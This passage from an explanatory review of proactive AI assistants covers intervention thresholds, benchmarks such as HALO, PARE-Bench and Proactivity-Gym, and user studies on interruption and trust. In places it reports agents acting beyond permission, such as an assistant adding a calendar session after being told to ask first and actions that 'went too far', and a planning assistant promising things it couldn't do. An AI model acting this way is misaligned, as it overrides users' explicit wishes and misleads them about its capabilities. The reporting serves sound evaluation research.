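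LookOut combined these approaches by taking the probability from a trained classifier and the utilities from people. An agent also needs to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. For coding agents, Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest combining signs such as how quickly the developer is editing, how long they have been idle, whether they are handling an emergency, what is on their calendar, and which messages they recently dismissed.

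### PRISM's rule for stepping in

PRISM, which Fu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, bases the decision on two predictions. One is the probability that the user needs help, p_need, and the other is the probability that they would accept it, p_accept. The agent steps in if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of missing a chance to help. If a missed chance costs twice as much as a false alarm, the agent needs a 33% chance of acceptance when it is certain of the need, 50% when p_need is 0.5, and 83% when p_need is 0.1.

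Under the rule, the agent steps in when the expected loss from doing so is no greater than the expected loss from staying silent. Stepping in causes a loss of C_FA if the user rejects the help, so its expected loss is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Staying silent causes a loss of C_FN if the user needed help and would have accepted it. Fu and colleagues calculate this expected loss as p_accept × p_need × C_FN.

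Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if need and acceptance are independent, but people are usually more willing to accept help when they need it. Suppose a user would accept help exactly when they need it, and both probabilities are 0.45. This is below the rule's threshold of 0.53, so the agent stays silent. But it should have stepped in, because the average loss would be 0.55 for stepping in and 0.9 for silence. The calculation also assigns no loss to help that the user accepts without needing it, even though reading an unnecessary message takes time.

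PRISM first makes a fast estimate of the probabilities, and uses slow, longer reasoning only if p_accept is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of decisions. Fu and colleagues compared this with never using slow reasoning and with always using it. The last column gives the time within which 95% of responses arrived.

| When the agent uses slow reasoning | Interventions that were unwanted | Average tokens | Response time |
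|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.9% | 510 | 176 ms |
| Always | 24.8% | 693 | 312 ms |
| Only near the threshold | 21.2% | 541 | 196 ms |

Saving effort on easy cases makes sense, because more reasoning is unlikely to change the decision. The more surprising result is that reasoning slowly about fewer cases worked better than reasoning slowly about all of them. The evidence for this is weak, because in another of the paper's tables, for what appears to be the same setting, the unwanted share is 26.9%, which is worse than always reasoning slowly.

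### How well PRISM works

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,800 examples produced by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They selected examples in which the larger model's help was accepted and its probabilities were accurate. They tested the trained model on 233 short records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would accept it. In a separate check, their verdicts agreed with those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

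About 23% of PRISM's interventions were unwanted, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for an earlier model trained to be proactive. PRISM also caught 99% of the chances to help. Human judges considered 26% of PRISM's interventions unwanted, compared with 30% of DeepSeek-R1's.

These figures are consistent with 178 welcome interventions, 53 unwanted ones and 2 missed chances, which add up to all 233 records. If those were the counts, PRISM stayed silent only twice, and was wrong both times. Its advantage would come from making suggestions that the judges thought users would accept, so the figures don't show that it stays silent at the right times.

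It is also unclear which rule produced the results. An appendix gives the threshold in the team's code as

p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

which rises with need, whereas the published threshold falls. With the same costs as before, this version requires a 17% chance of acceptance when p_need is 0.1 and 67% when the need is certain. An agent using it would be most reluctant to help the users who most needed help.

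The experiments show how much such a rule depends on accurate probabilities. Before the special training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 28% unwanted interventions and caught 92% of chances to help. A threshold that varied with estimated need did worse on both measures, with 32% unwanted and 72% caught. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities didn't match how often events actually happened. They say the varying threshold does better after training, but their tables include no results for a fixed threshold with the trained model.

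A standard correction reduced the average calibration error from 22 to 12 percentage points for need and from 13 to 7 for acceptance. Near a threshold, an error of 12 points can still lead the assistant to the wrong choice. In the flight example, an assistant that estimates p at 0.30 would notify the user, but it should stay silent if the true value is 0.18.

Developers can adjust PRISM without retraining it by changing the penalties for false alarms and missed chances. When Fu and colleagues raised the false-alarm penalty from a quarter of the missed-chance penalty to slightly above it, the unwanted share fell from 30% to 23%, but the share of chances that the agent caught also fell from 100% to 90%.

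Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missing a chance to help does more harm as a deadline approaches, and that a false alarm does less harm when the user is visibly stuck. PRISM assigns a fixed penalty to each error and does not factor in that an agent that stays silent now can still help later. Fu and colleagues also want hard rules to ensure that the gate never suppresses a critical security warning.

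### Why predicting need is not enough

An assistant's best choice can change even when the probability that the user needs help stays the same. Suppose it is 90% sure that a user needs help with a cancelled flight. If it has permission to rebook and knows of a suitable flight, rebooking is worth 8.8 points and notifying 5.2, so it should rebook. If the only flight left arrives after the user's meeting, a new ticket is useless and the assistant should just notify them. If the user is in the air without a connection and the assistant isn't allowed to buy anything, it should wait until they land.

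A threshold that suits one step may also be wrong for another. An agent that rebooks whenever p is above 0.5 loses 0.8 points on average when p is 0.6, while notifying would have gained 2.8. When p is 0.3, the same agent does nothing and misses a small gain from notifying.

Stronger evidence of need can make a step less useful. A user who has spent an hour searching the airline's website almost certainly needs another flight, but doesn't need to be told about the cancellation. According to Tang and colleagues, a fixed threshold on need is guaranteed to work only if a step's added value rises with need and everything else that affects its value is fixed or properly averaged out.

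Fu and colleagues tested PRISM with each of its two predictions alone. The share of unwanted interventions was 29% with need alone and 62.5% with acceptance alone, compared with 23% with both. These results support using both, but the 62.5% is hard to reconcile with the counts above. An agent that already stepped in on 231 of 233 records could add only two more interventions, too few to raise the unwanted share from 23% to 62.5%.

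Tang and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would label each situation with the drawbacks and benefits of several possible steps. They could then compare an agent that predicts need and always responds the same way with one that estimates the value of each step.

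## How well do current agents judge when to step in?

Researchers test an agent's judgement by giving it some situations where help is useful and others where it is unwelcome, then counting its mistakes. The results depend heavily on which situations they choose.

### What a fair test needs

Imagine a travel assistant that decides once a minute, over an eight-hour day, whether to step in. It makes 480 decisions, and the user needs help at only five of those moments. Three versions of the assistant might perform like this:

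| Assistant | Needs caught | False interventions | Accuracy | Interventions that were right | False interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 of 5 | 0 | 99.0% | none made | 0 |
| Eager | 4 of 5 | 12 | 97.3% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Careful | 4 of 5 | 2 | 99.4% | 67% | 0.25 |

The silent assistant is useless, yet its accuracy is higher than the eager one's and almost as high as the careful one's. Tang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report first how common needs are, and then precision (the share of interventions that were right), recall (the share of needs the agent caught) and the number of false interventions per hour.

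The eager assistant steps in at only 2.5% of the moments when nobody needs it. About 97% of its interventions would be right in a test with equal numbers of moments with and without a need, but only 25% are right in the user's actual day, because moments without a need are much more common. A fair test therefore has to include the long stretches when the assistant should stay silent.

It also has to set a time window for each need. If an airline cancels an evening flight at 7:00 and the other flights sell out at 10:00, a warning is useful only between those times. Suppose the assistant sends warnings at 7:05, 8:00 and 10:30. Under Tang and colleagues' scoring, only one warning per event can count as correct, so recall is 100% but precision is one third. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.5. If the best time was 7:30, the 7:05 warning counts because it is the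 closest, at 25 minutes early.

Finally, a test should let the agent's actions change what happens next. A user who hears about the cancellation at 7:05 will probably rebook, which makes a second warning at 8:00 pointless. But in a recording of a day without the assistant, the user is still unaware at 8:00, so the second warning looks useful. Of thirteen tests and studies that Tang and colleagues classified, eight used isolated cases or recordings, three used simulated interaction, and two involved real people using a system.

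### Two earlier designs

ProactiveBench (Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a model written descriptions of what a user is doing, and the model decides whether to propose a task. Its test set has 233 real events, including some where the model should propose nothing. A second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals, stands in for the user. According to Pei and colleagues, Lu and colleagues reported an F1 score of 66.47%. The events are separate cases, so the test leaves out the long stretches of a day when nothing happens. It also scores only the proposal. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that neither the user nor the agent carries anything out, so an evaluator has no changing state to check.

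PROBE, from 2025, has 1,000 invented cases from professional life. In each, the agent searches long documents for a problem nobody has mentioned and selects a plan to fix it. This tests whether an agent can find hidden problems, but every case contains one, so an agent is never penalized for always stepping in.

### HALO's 8,000 responses

In HALO, which Pei and colleagues published in October 2026, silence can be the right response. It has 400 scenarios about 50 invented people, each with email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet, databases and files. The scenarios cover four kinds of need in equal numbers:

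- a future activity lacks something it requires;
- an activity that has already started can't continue;
- something bad may happen;
- the person could gain an optional benefit.

Each scenario unfolds over four to six events. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios so that help would be too early after at least one event and too late after at least one later event. The agent also has to look up at least one important fact in a database or file. Human reviewers checked every scenario and sent 111 back for revision.

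Pei and colleagues tested ten models at two points in each scenario, which gave 800 responses per model. At each point the model received the events so far and could look up more information before taking one action or none. Twenty annotators judged whether the responses were acceptable. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

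The models drew the user's attention to something in 69% of responses, prepared something in 4% and carried out an action in 16%. They stayed silent in the remaining 11%. The table gives most results as shares of all 800 responses. The last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only the responses in which the model stepped in.

| Model | Silent | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable | Acceptable when it stepped in |
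|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.88% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.75% | 66% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.25% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.63% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.75% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.4% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.13% | 55% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 23.9% | 18.3% | 54.13% | 53% |
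| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.75% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.50% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.38% | 28% |

The two best models also stayed silent most often. Annotators accepted Claude Opus 5.5's help about as often as Grok 4.7's. Claude scored higher overall because it stayed silent nine times as often, and annotators accepted 79% of those silences.

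Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early or went too far. Across all responses, the models were too early almost three times as often as too late, and went too far about twice as often as they did too little. This held for all four kinds of need and all ten areas of life in the test, from household management to travel.

The 61.20% depends partly on the test's design, because a test with more early moments gives agents more chances to speak too soon. HALO spreads its moments fairly evenly across the events in each scenario, but real life doesn't space them that way. The annotators also judged responses rather than moments, so there is no separate list of the moments when silence was right, and nobody can calculate recall the way the travel example does.

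### When stepping in more often helps

Pei and colleagues also compared two pairs of models at moments that both models in a pair had faced. In each pair, one model stepped in much more often than the other, which raised acceptability in one pair and lowered it in the other.

| From the quieter model to the more active one | Shared moments | Change in how often it stepped in | Change in acceptability |
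|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B to Qwen 3.8 27B | 201 | +27.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 623 | +28.9 points | −14.8 points |

The difference probably depends on how often the quieter model was right to stay silent. Across all its responses, annotators rejected 47% of Qwen 3.5 9B's silences, so replacing them with help had a good chance of improving the result. They rejected only 24% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. At the shared moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.9 points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 points from having fewer acceptable silences.

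These comparisons don't isolate the effect of stepping in more often, because the larger Qwen model is also newer and two models may look up different facts at the same moment. But the comparisons show why a developer can't improve every agent by making it quieter. Qwen 3.8 27B never stayed silent when annotators thought it should have helped, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because it stayed silent only three times in 800 responses.

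Having agents look things up may help more than making them more or less active overall. Annotators accepted 59% of attention-drawing messages when the model had read a relevant database or file, and 41% when it hadn't. Part of that gap exists because models look things up more at some moments than at others. Pei and colleagues found a difference of about 9 percentage points after adjusting for the moment and the model.

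Well-timed interventions could still fail by doing too little or too much. Among well-timed messages that annotators rejected, 53% did too little. In one household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B told the user to free a stuck panel but gave no usable service contact, while Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on a stored instruction not to pry at the panel and explained how to arrange a service visit. Among well-timed actions that annotators rejected, 76% went too far. At three-quarters of those moments, another model had offered an acceptable message or preparation instead.

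### Proposals to a simulated phone user

HALO resets the person's apps before every decision, so an agent's earlier messages don't affect the situations it faces later. In PARE-Bench, which Nathani and colleagues released in April 2026, the situation develops over the course of a task. It has 143 tasks on a simulated phone, where a language model plays the user. The simulated user has to open apps and move from screen to screen, as a person would, while the assistant can read all the apps directly.

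The assistant watches what the user does and either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries it out. A run lasts at most ten turns, and the software then checks whether the apps are in the state the user's goal requires. For example, if a roommate texts that they are out of soap while the user is writing a shopping list, soap should end up on the list.

Sometimes the simulated user looked for more information before accepting or refusing a proposal. The last four columns of the table are shares of proposals.

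| Model | Goals reached | Turns with a proposal | Accepted at once | Refused at once | User looked for information first | Run ended first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 61.5% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 72.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 64.1% | 7.4% | 23.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 16.5% | 65.6% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
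| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 56.3% | 14.1% | 26.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.0% | 49.9% | 15.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 2.8% |

The user never answered most of the proposals they set aside, because the run ended while they were still looking. About 14% of Claude's proposals and 22% of GPT-5's remained unresolved, counting both these and the proposals that had received no response when the run ended. Longer runs would have settled some of them.

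When a user sets aside an assistant's proposal, Nathani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assistant spoke too early. An assistant can read a whole email as soon as it arrives, while the user sees only the sender, the subject and the first few words. If the assistant immediately proposes a meeting in response, the user can't tell whether the meeting makes sense. The same proposal would be easier to accept after the user had opened the email.

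Claude and Gemini 3 Flash reached almost the same share of goals, but Claude made proposals on a third fewer turns. Neither was reliable; Claude, for example, reached 60.8% of the goals at least once in four attempts but only 18.2% in all four. These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current agents.

PARE-Bench also shows that an agent can be much better at proposing actions the user accepts than at carrying them out. The simulated user eventually accepted 64% of Qwen 3 4B's proposals and 70% of GPT-5's, but Qwen reached only half as many goals. It often identified something the user wanted and then failed to do it.

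Acceptance also depends on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 tasks, Claude had an acceptance rate of 80% and a success rate of 45.5% when GPT-5-mini played the user, as in the main test. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user, those rates fell to 50% and 26%. Nathani and colleagues say that the ranking of assistants stayed the same whichever model played the user, which is roughly true of acceptance but not of success. With Qwen as the user, Gemini 3 Flash reached more goals than Claude (44.5% compared with 36.5%).

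### Ten scenarios that last a week or more

Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues published in September 2026, follows an agent over seven to ten simulated days. In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good assistant notices that Jordan also needs a £10 cable and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. If Jordan buys the monitor, the wrong cable arrives with it, and the assistant should help replace it. On Sunday the price drops by £15. Jordan can claim the difference if he or she has already bought the monitor; otherwise, the assistant should mention the new price.

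Each of the ten scenarios has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they want to approve in advance. At some moments, the agent should do nothing because the need has already passed. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 23 combinations, and ran each combination 90 times.

The work gets a quality score from 0 to 100, based on fixed checks and the judgments of two language models. A second score covers a moment in each scenario when two tasks compete for time or resources. For example, Jordan has only 20 minutes free on Tuesday, which isn't enough to both review a purchase and discuss the warranty. Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait, so the agent has to deal with the purchase and explicitly postpone the warranty discussion. A third score is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that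 meant preparing, suggesting or acting.

| Model and harness | Quality of work | Chose the urgent task and postponed the other | Went as far as the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% |
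| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 53.3 | 13.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, OpenClaw | 45.5 | 3.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% |

The harness, the software around the model, made a large difference to scheduling. Moving Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its scheduling score by 21 points, though it went as far as the user wanted slightly less often. A model's test results therefore depend partly on the harness.

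The low scheduling scores understate how well the agents prioritized. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent that dealt with Jordan's purchase and left the warranty for Sunday without explicitly postponing it would score zero. That omission matters if the agent then forgets the warranty, but it is a different fault from choosing the wrong task.

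Oh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning in the main experiments. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol its highest reasoning setting in Codex, the quality of its work rose from 50 to 59 and its scheduling score rose from 10% to 17%, but it went as far as the user wanted about as often as before.

Oh and colleagues found agents doing too little. When the user had left it to the agent to act, agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. This seems at first to contradict HALO, in which Pei and colleagues found agents doing too much.

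The two results are compatible because the tests catch different mistakes. The most common error in HALO is speaking too early, which an agent can do without permission to act. In Proactivity-Gym, agents fall short on tasks that the user explicitly handed over. An assistant would make both mistakes if it sent premature warnings about a flight and then asked for approval to make a booking the user had already approved. Telling it to be more cautious would reduce the warnings but make it more likely to ask for approval it already has.

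### Improved outcomes and approving judges

The tests differ in whether they check that the user's situation improved or that somebody liked what the agent did.

| Test | Can silence be right? | Do the agent's actions affect later events? | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench | Yes | No | Labels for need, and a model that predicts acceptance |
| PROBE | No | No | Whether the agent found the planted problem and chose a suitable plan |
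| HALO | Yes | No | One person's verdict on each response |
| PARE-Bench | Yes, on particular turns | Yes | The final state of the apps; acceptance counted separately |
| Proactivity-Gym | Yes, in some tasks | Yes | Fixed checks, comparison with the user's wishes, and judges |

PARE-Bench's success rate is the clearest measure of an improved state. Software checks the apps, so an agent can't raise the score with a persuasive proposal that it fails to carry out. The simulated user could reach a goal alone, so success doesn't prove that the assistant helped. But with Gemma 3 4B as the assistant, the pair reached only 3% of goals, which suggests that the user seldom succeeded without competent help. The success rate also doesn't measure how much of the user's attention the proposals take.

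Proactivity-Gym uses fixed checks to test whether the agent made the changes a task required, but its quality score averages the results with judges' opinions, and a good suggestion that changes nothing gets full marks. A score of 67 therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 67% of the user's problems.

The same judges also rated how much a user would trust each agent, and these ratings are the least convincing part of the test. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5, although it went too far or not far enough in almost half its tasks. Across runs, the trust ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent respected the user's wishes (0.23). People in the project's human study, by contrast, lost trust sharply after a single overstep.

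The two judge models agreed on 90% of the scheduling decisions, but that is less reassuring than it looks because one answer was rare, as with the silent travel assistant. One model judged 12.5% of the decisions correct and the other 7.9%, so they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44.

HALO avoids this problem by using human annotators, but it measures only their approval. An annotator can recognize a message that is obviously premature or an action that breaks an instruction, but has to imagine what the message would have led to. Only one annotator judged each response, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The twenty annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds, and someone else might welcome a reminder that they considered intrusive.

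Automating those verdicts would be difficult. Pei and colleagues trained a small model on 7,600 of them and tested it on the other 400, where it agreed with the annotators 56% of the time. Since annotators accepted 55% of all responses, a program that always answered "acceptable" would probably have done about as well.

HALO, PARE-Bench and Proactivity-Gym don't measure false interventions per hour. They compress events and leave out most of the time when nothing happens. HALO, for example, builds each of its four to six events around a single need. Grok 4.7 came third in HALO while staying silent in fewer than 4% of its responses. On an ordinary afternoon, an assistant might see a hundred emails and calendar changes that require nothing from anyone, and if it spoke up at Grok's rate, it would send the user more than ninety messages.

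## Does unprompted help leave people better off?

Simulated users don't lose their train of thought when an assistant interrupts them, and judges only read about its work. To learn whether unprompted help is worth the interruption, researchers have to study people who are busy with something else when the help arrives.

### What an interruption costs

In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008), Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey compared notifications that appeared immediately with ones that software held until the user reached a break in a task. People found the delayed notifications less frustrating and responded to them faster. An agent may therefore be able to make a message less disruptive by waiting for a break.

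Timing should matter even more for programmers, who can need 10 minutes to an hour to recover from an interruption. Bui and Evangelopoulos also cite a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. So developers' work may be interrupted even when an assistant stays silent, for example if they keep stopping to check whether a test has finished. An assistant that reliably reported the result might prevent some of those checks, though the 2018 study didn't test this.

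### Help while programming

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unprompted suggestions help people get more done. They had 65 students program for 20 minutes each with an ordinary chat assistant and with one that also made suggestions unasked. The order was random. The proactive assistant waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. If the student's code produced an error, it offered help at once. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

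Students completed 12% to 18% more tasks with the proactive assistants. But some of this gain may have come from the assistants' ability to read the students' code, rather than from their unprompted help. Students had to describe their code to the ordinary assistant or paste it in. A fairer comparison would use an assistant that could read the code but helped only when asked.

Each student tried one of three proactive versions. Two followed the timing rules above, and one of those could also preview a suggestion inside the student's code. The third waited only five seconds between suggestions and offered five at a time instead of three. Students still got more done with it than with the ordinary assistant, but according to Bui and Evangelopoulos, 47% preferred it to the ordinary assistant, compared with 90% for a version with better timing. The third version also lacked some of the instructions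 that guided the model's suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason fewer students preferred it. At work, people might turn off an assistant this annoying and lose the extra productivity.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, studied the timing of automatic code suggestions over two months of people's everyday work. They invited 25 researchers and developers, of whom nine used the tool enough to be included. In the first phase, suggestions appeared after every keystroke. In the second, the tool waited for a pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. In the third, it adjusted the wait every minute, shortening it when the developer had recently accepted more suggestions and allowing more time when the developer seemed to be debugging.

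| Phase | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% |

Most of the improvement came from waiting about a second, not from adapting the wait. The tool also generated about 74% fewer suggestions for each one developers accepted, which saved computing power. But the number of accepted suggestions didn't rise. The phases differed in length and use, so these counts don't show whether developers got more usable code per day or just fewer suggestions to dismiss.

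Al Awad and colleagues also counted suggestions that developers dismissed within 0.3 seconds, presumably without reading them. These fell from 8.3% of all suggestions to 0.3%. But this drop explains little of the rise in acceptance, because leaving these suggestions out would raise the first phase's acceptance rate only to 5.3%.

The phases ran in a fixed order, so the developers' tasks or their familiarity with the tool may have changed along with the delay. Most had never used this kind of AI tool in their code editor. Al Awad and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the fixed and adaptive delays (p = 0.045), but this difference is especially uncertain because their test treats all 2,257 suggestions as independent when they came from the same nine people.

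### Going further than the user wanted

In Oh and colleagues' study of trust, 30 students and professionals read written accounts of an assistant's behaviour and imagined being its user. In one account, someone taking a language class tells the assistant always to ask before adding a review session to their calendar. The assistant asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, in a free slot and with every detail correct.

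Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale as each week progressed. When the assistant followed the user's wishes and then went too far or not far enough, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. When the assistant returned to what the user wanted, trust rose by only 1.27. In the sequence where it behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the assistant's last step as highly appropriate.

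Participants minded acting without permission more than asking for unnecessary approval. When the user had asked to approve each step, participants in 68% of comparisons chose an assistant that asked first but left something out over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead, only 15% chose incomplete work over a complete proposal that asked for unnecessary approval. Asking is therefore usually the safer choice for an assistant that is unsure how much freedom it has.

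Oh and colleagues also asked about timing. Participants would accept correct help that competed with the user's current work in 27% of cases, but they would accept help prepared overnight in 98%, even if they had to correct it in the morning. The 27% is low partly because of how the team designed the choice. In one case, a user needs 8 of their 10 remaining units of AI use to finish a job application due that day, and the immediate help would use 6 units. It would be sensible to decline that help even if the user didn't mind interruptions. When immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64% still preferred to have it done overnight.

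These answers show what people think they would want. Nobody in the study had to deal with a bad calendar entry or correct a draft in their own work, and people may be more or less forgiving when they do.

### Why acceptance misleads

Al Awad and colleagues warn against equating acceptance of a suggestion with benefit, because a developer may accept routine code and then rewrite it, or reject correct code over its style. Acceptance is a tempting measure because it can be counted automatically.

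Acceptance rates also tend to be higher at easy moments, so they can make a useless assistant look best. Suppose an assistant could speak at ten moments in a day. At eight of them, the user is already about to do what it suggests, so they accept 90% of the time but gain nothing. At the other two, the user has overlooked a problem. They are sceptical and accept only half the time, but each acceptance saves 20 minutes. Every message takes half a minute to read.

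| When the assistant speaks | Messages accepted | Average minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the eight easy moments | 90% | −4 |
| At all ten moments | 82% | 15 |
| Only at the two difficult moments | 50% | 19 |

The assistant with the highest acceptance rate is the only one that wastes the user's time. Tang and colleagues add that an agent can get a high rate through persuasive defaults, such as a pre-ticked box.

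Developers who train an agent on users' responses also have to decide how to count the times it stayed silent and so got no response. Al Awad and colleagues' adaptive rule sets the acceptance rate to zero if the programmer neither accepted nor rejected anything in the past minute. A programmer who spent that minute reading documentation is counted the same as one who rejected every suggestion, and the tool starts to wait longer. This does little harm because the wait never exceeds 1.6 seconds. If an agent used the same rule to decide whether to speak at all, staying silent could make it more likely to stay silent again.

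Response counts have a similar problem. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 graduate students a planning assistant for 14 days. It asked about their plans every morning and how the day had gone every evening. The study produced 336 conversations, exactly two per person per day, which would look like perfect uptake on a product dashboard. But while students took up some suggestions and negotiated others, they also corrected the assistant's assumptions, resisted its advice and sometimes disengaged. The assistant could be rigid, move the conversation on too early, and promise things it couldn't do. Both versions of the assistant that the students used checked in daily, so the study can't show whether they would have planned just as well without it.

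### Randomizing each decision

Instead of counting acceptances, a developer might predict who is in trouble and have the agent speak only to them, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that speaking will help. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested was good at recognizing when software agents were failing, yet interrupting them lowered their success rate. A better predictor would interrupt fewer people who are doing well, but it wouldn't make the message more useful to those in trouble.

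Tang and colleagues suggest using micro-randomized trials to measure the effect of sending a message compared with staying silent. In these trials, the agent is randomly assigned to speak or stay silent at each suitable moment.

Suppose a coding assistant has a suggestion ready at 200 moments when a developer is working on a bug. Each time, it randomly shows or withholds the suggestion, then records whether the developer fixes the bug within half an hour. If developers fix 62 of 100 bugs when they see the suggestion and 50 of 100 when they don't, showing it raises the success rate by an estimated 12 percentage points. Developers might have accepted 40 of the 100 suggestions they saw, but they would have fixed many of those bugs anyway.

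A trial this small wouldn't show whether the suggestions help, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 26-point gain. With 1,000 moments in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a gain of about 8 to 16 points. It would be wider if the moments came from only a few developers, because results from the same developer tend to be similar. Researchers would also have to measure the suggestions' drawbacks, such as time lost on other work.

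Some messages shouldn't be randomized. An assistant that notices a thief emptying its user's bank account should warn the user, even if researchers could learn something from withholding the warning. Tang and colleagues would restrict trials to cases where it is unclear which choice is better, and require ethics approval and safeguards.

### Reusing old decisions

Researchers can sometimes use the records of an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose an assistant made some of its choices at random, speaking 50% of the time when a developer was idle and 20% of the time when they were typing. Its log contains 200 moments.

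| Developer | Assistant | Probability of this choice | Moments | Bugs fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Spoke | 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Idle | Stayed silent | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Typing | Spoke | 0.2 | 20 | 10 |
| Typing | Stayed silent | 0.8 | 80 | 56 |

Developers fixed 126 of the 200 bugs in time, or 63%. The company wants to know what would happen if the assistant always spoke to idle developers and never to those who were typing. The standard method multiplies each recorded outcome by

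probability of the choice under the new rule / probability under the old rule

and averages the results. The new rule would always speak to an idle developer, while the old one did so half the time, so each of those moments counts 1 / 0.5, or 2 times. Each moment of silence while a developer was typing counts 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 times. The new rule would never make the other two choices, so they count for nothing. The estimated success rate is

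(35 × 2 + 56 × 1.25) / 200 = 70%.

The estimate from the same log for an assistant that never speaks is (25 × 2 + 56 × 1.25) / 200, or 60%. The old assistant was therefore 3 percentage points better than silence, and the new rule would be 10 points better.

This works only if the old assistant sometimes made every choice that the new rule might make. If it had never spoken to a developer who was typing, the log would have no record of what happens when it does. The adaptive rule in the two-month study calculates a single delay from the developer's recent behaviour, so its records can't be reweighted to test a different one. The log also has to include the probability of each choice and everything that influenced it. For example, if the old assistant spoke more often to idle developers with easy bugs and nobody recorded this, its help would look more effective than it was.

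The method becomes unreliable when one decision affects the next, as it usually does when an agent interrupts someone. Researchers then have to multiply the ratios for the whole sequence. Ten decisions with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual days could determine the result.

Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend recording both the messages an agent showed and those it considered but withheld. They would also run new rules in the background during normal work and have people label the best choice at sampled moments, using only what the agent could have known at the time. This would reveal some missed opportunities, but labels are opinions about what would have helped, so they can't replace comparing what people achieved with and without the message.

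### Nobody has followed users for long

None of the 13 tests and studies that Tang and colleagues classified followed individual users' outcomes over the long term. The two that involved real people each lack something the other has.

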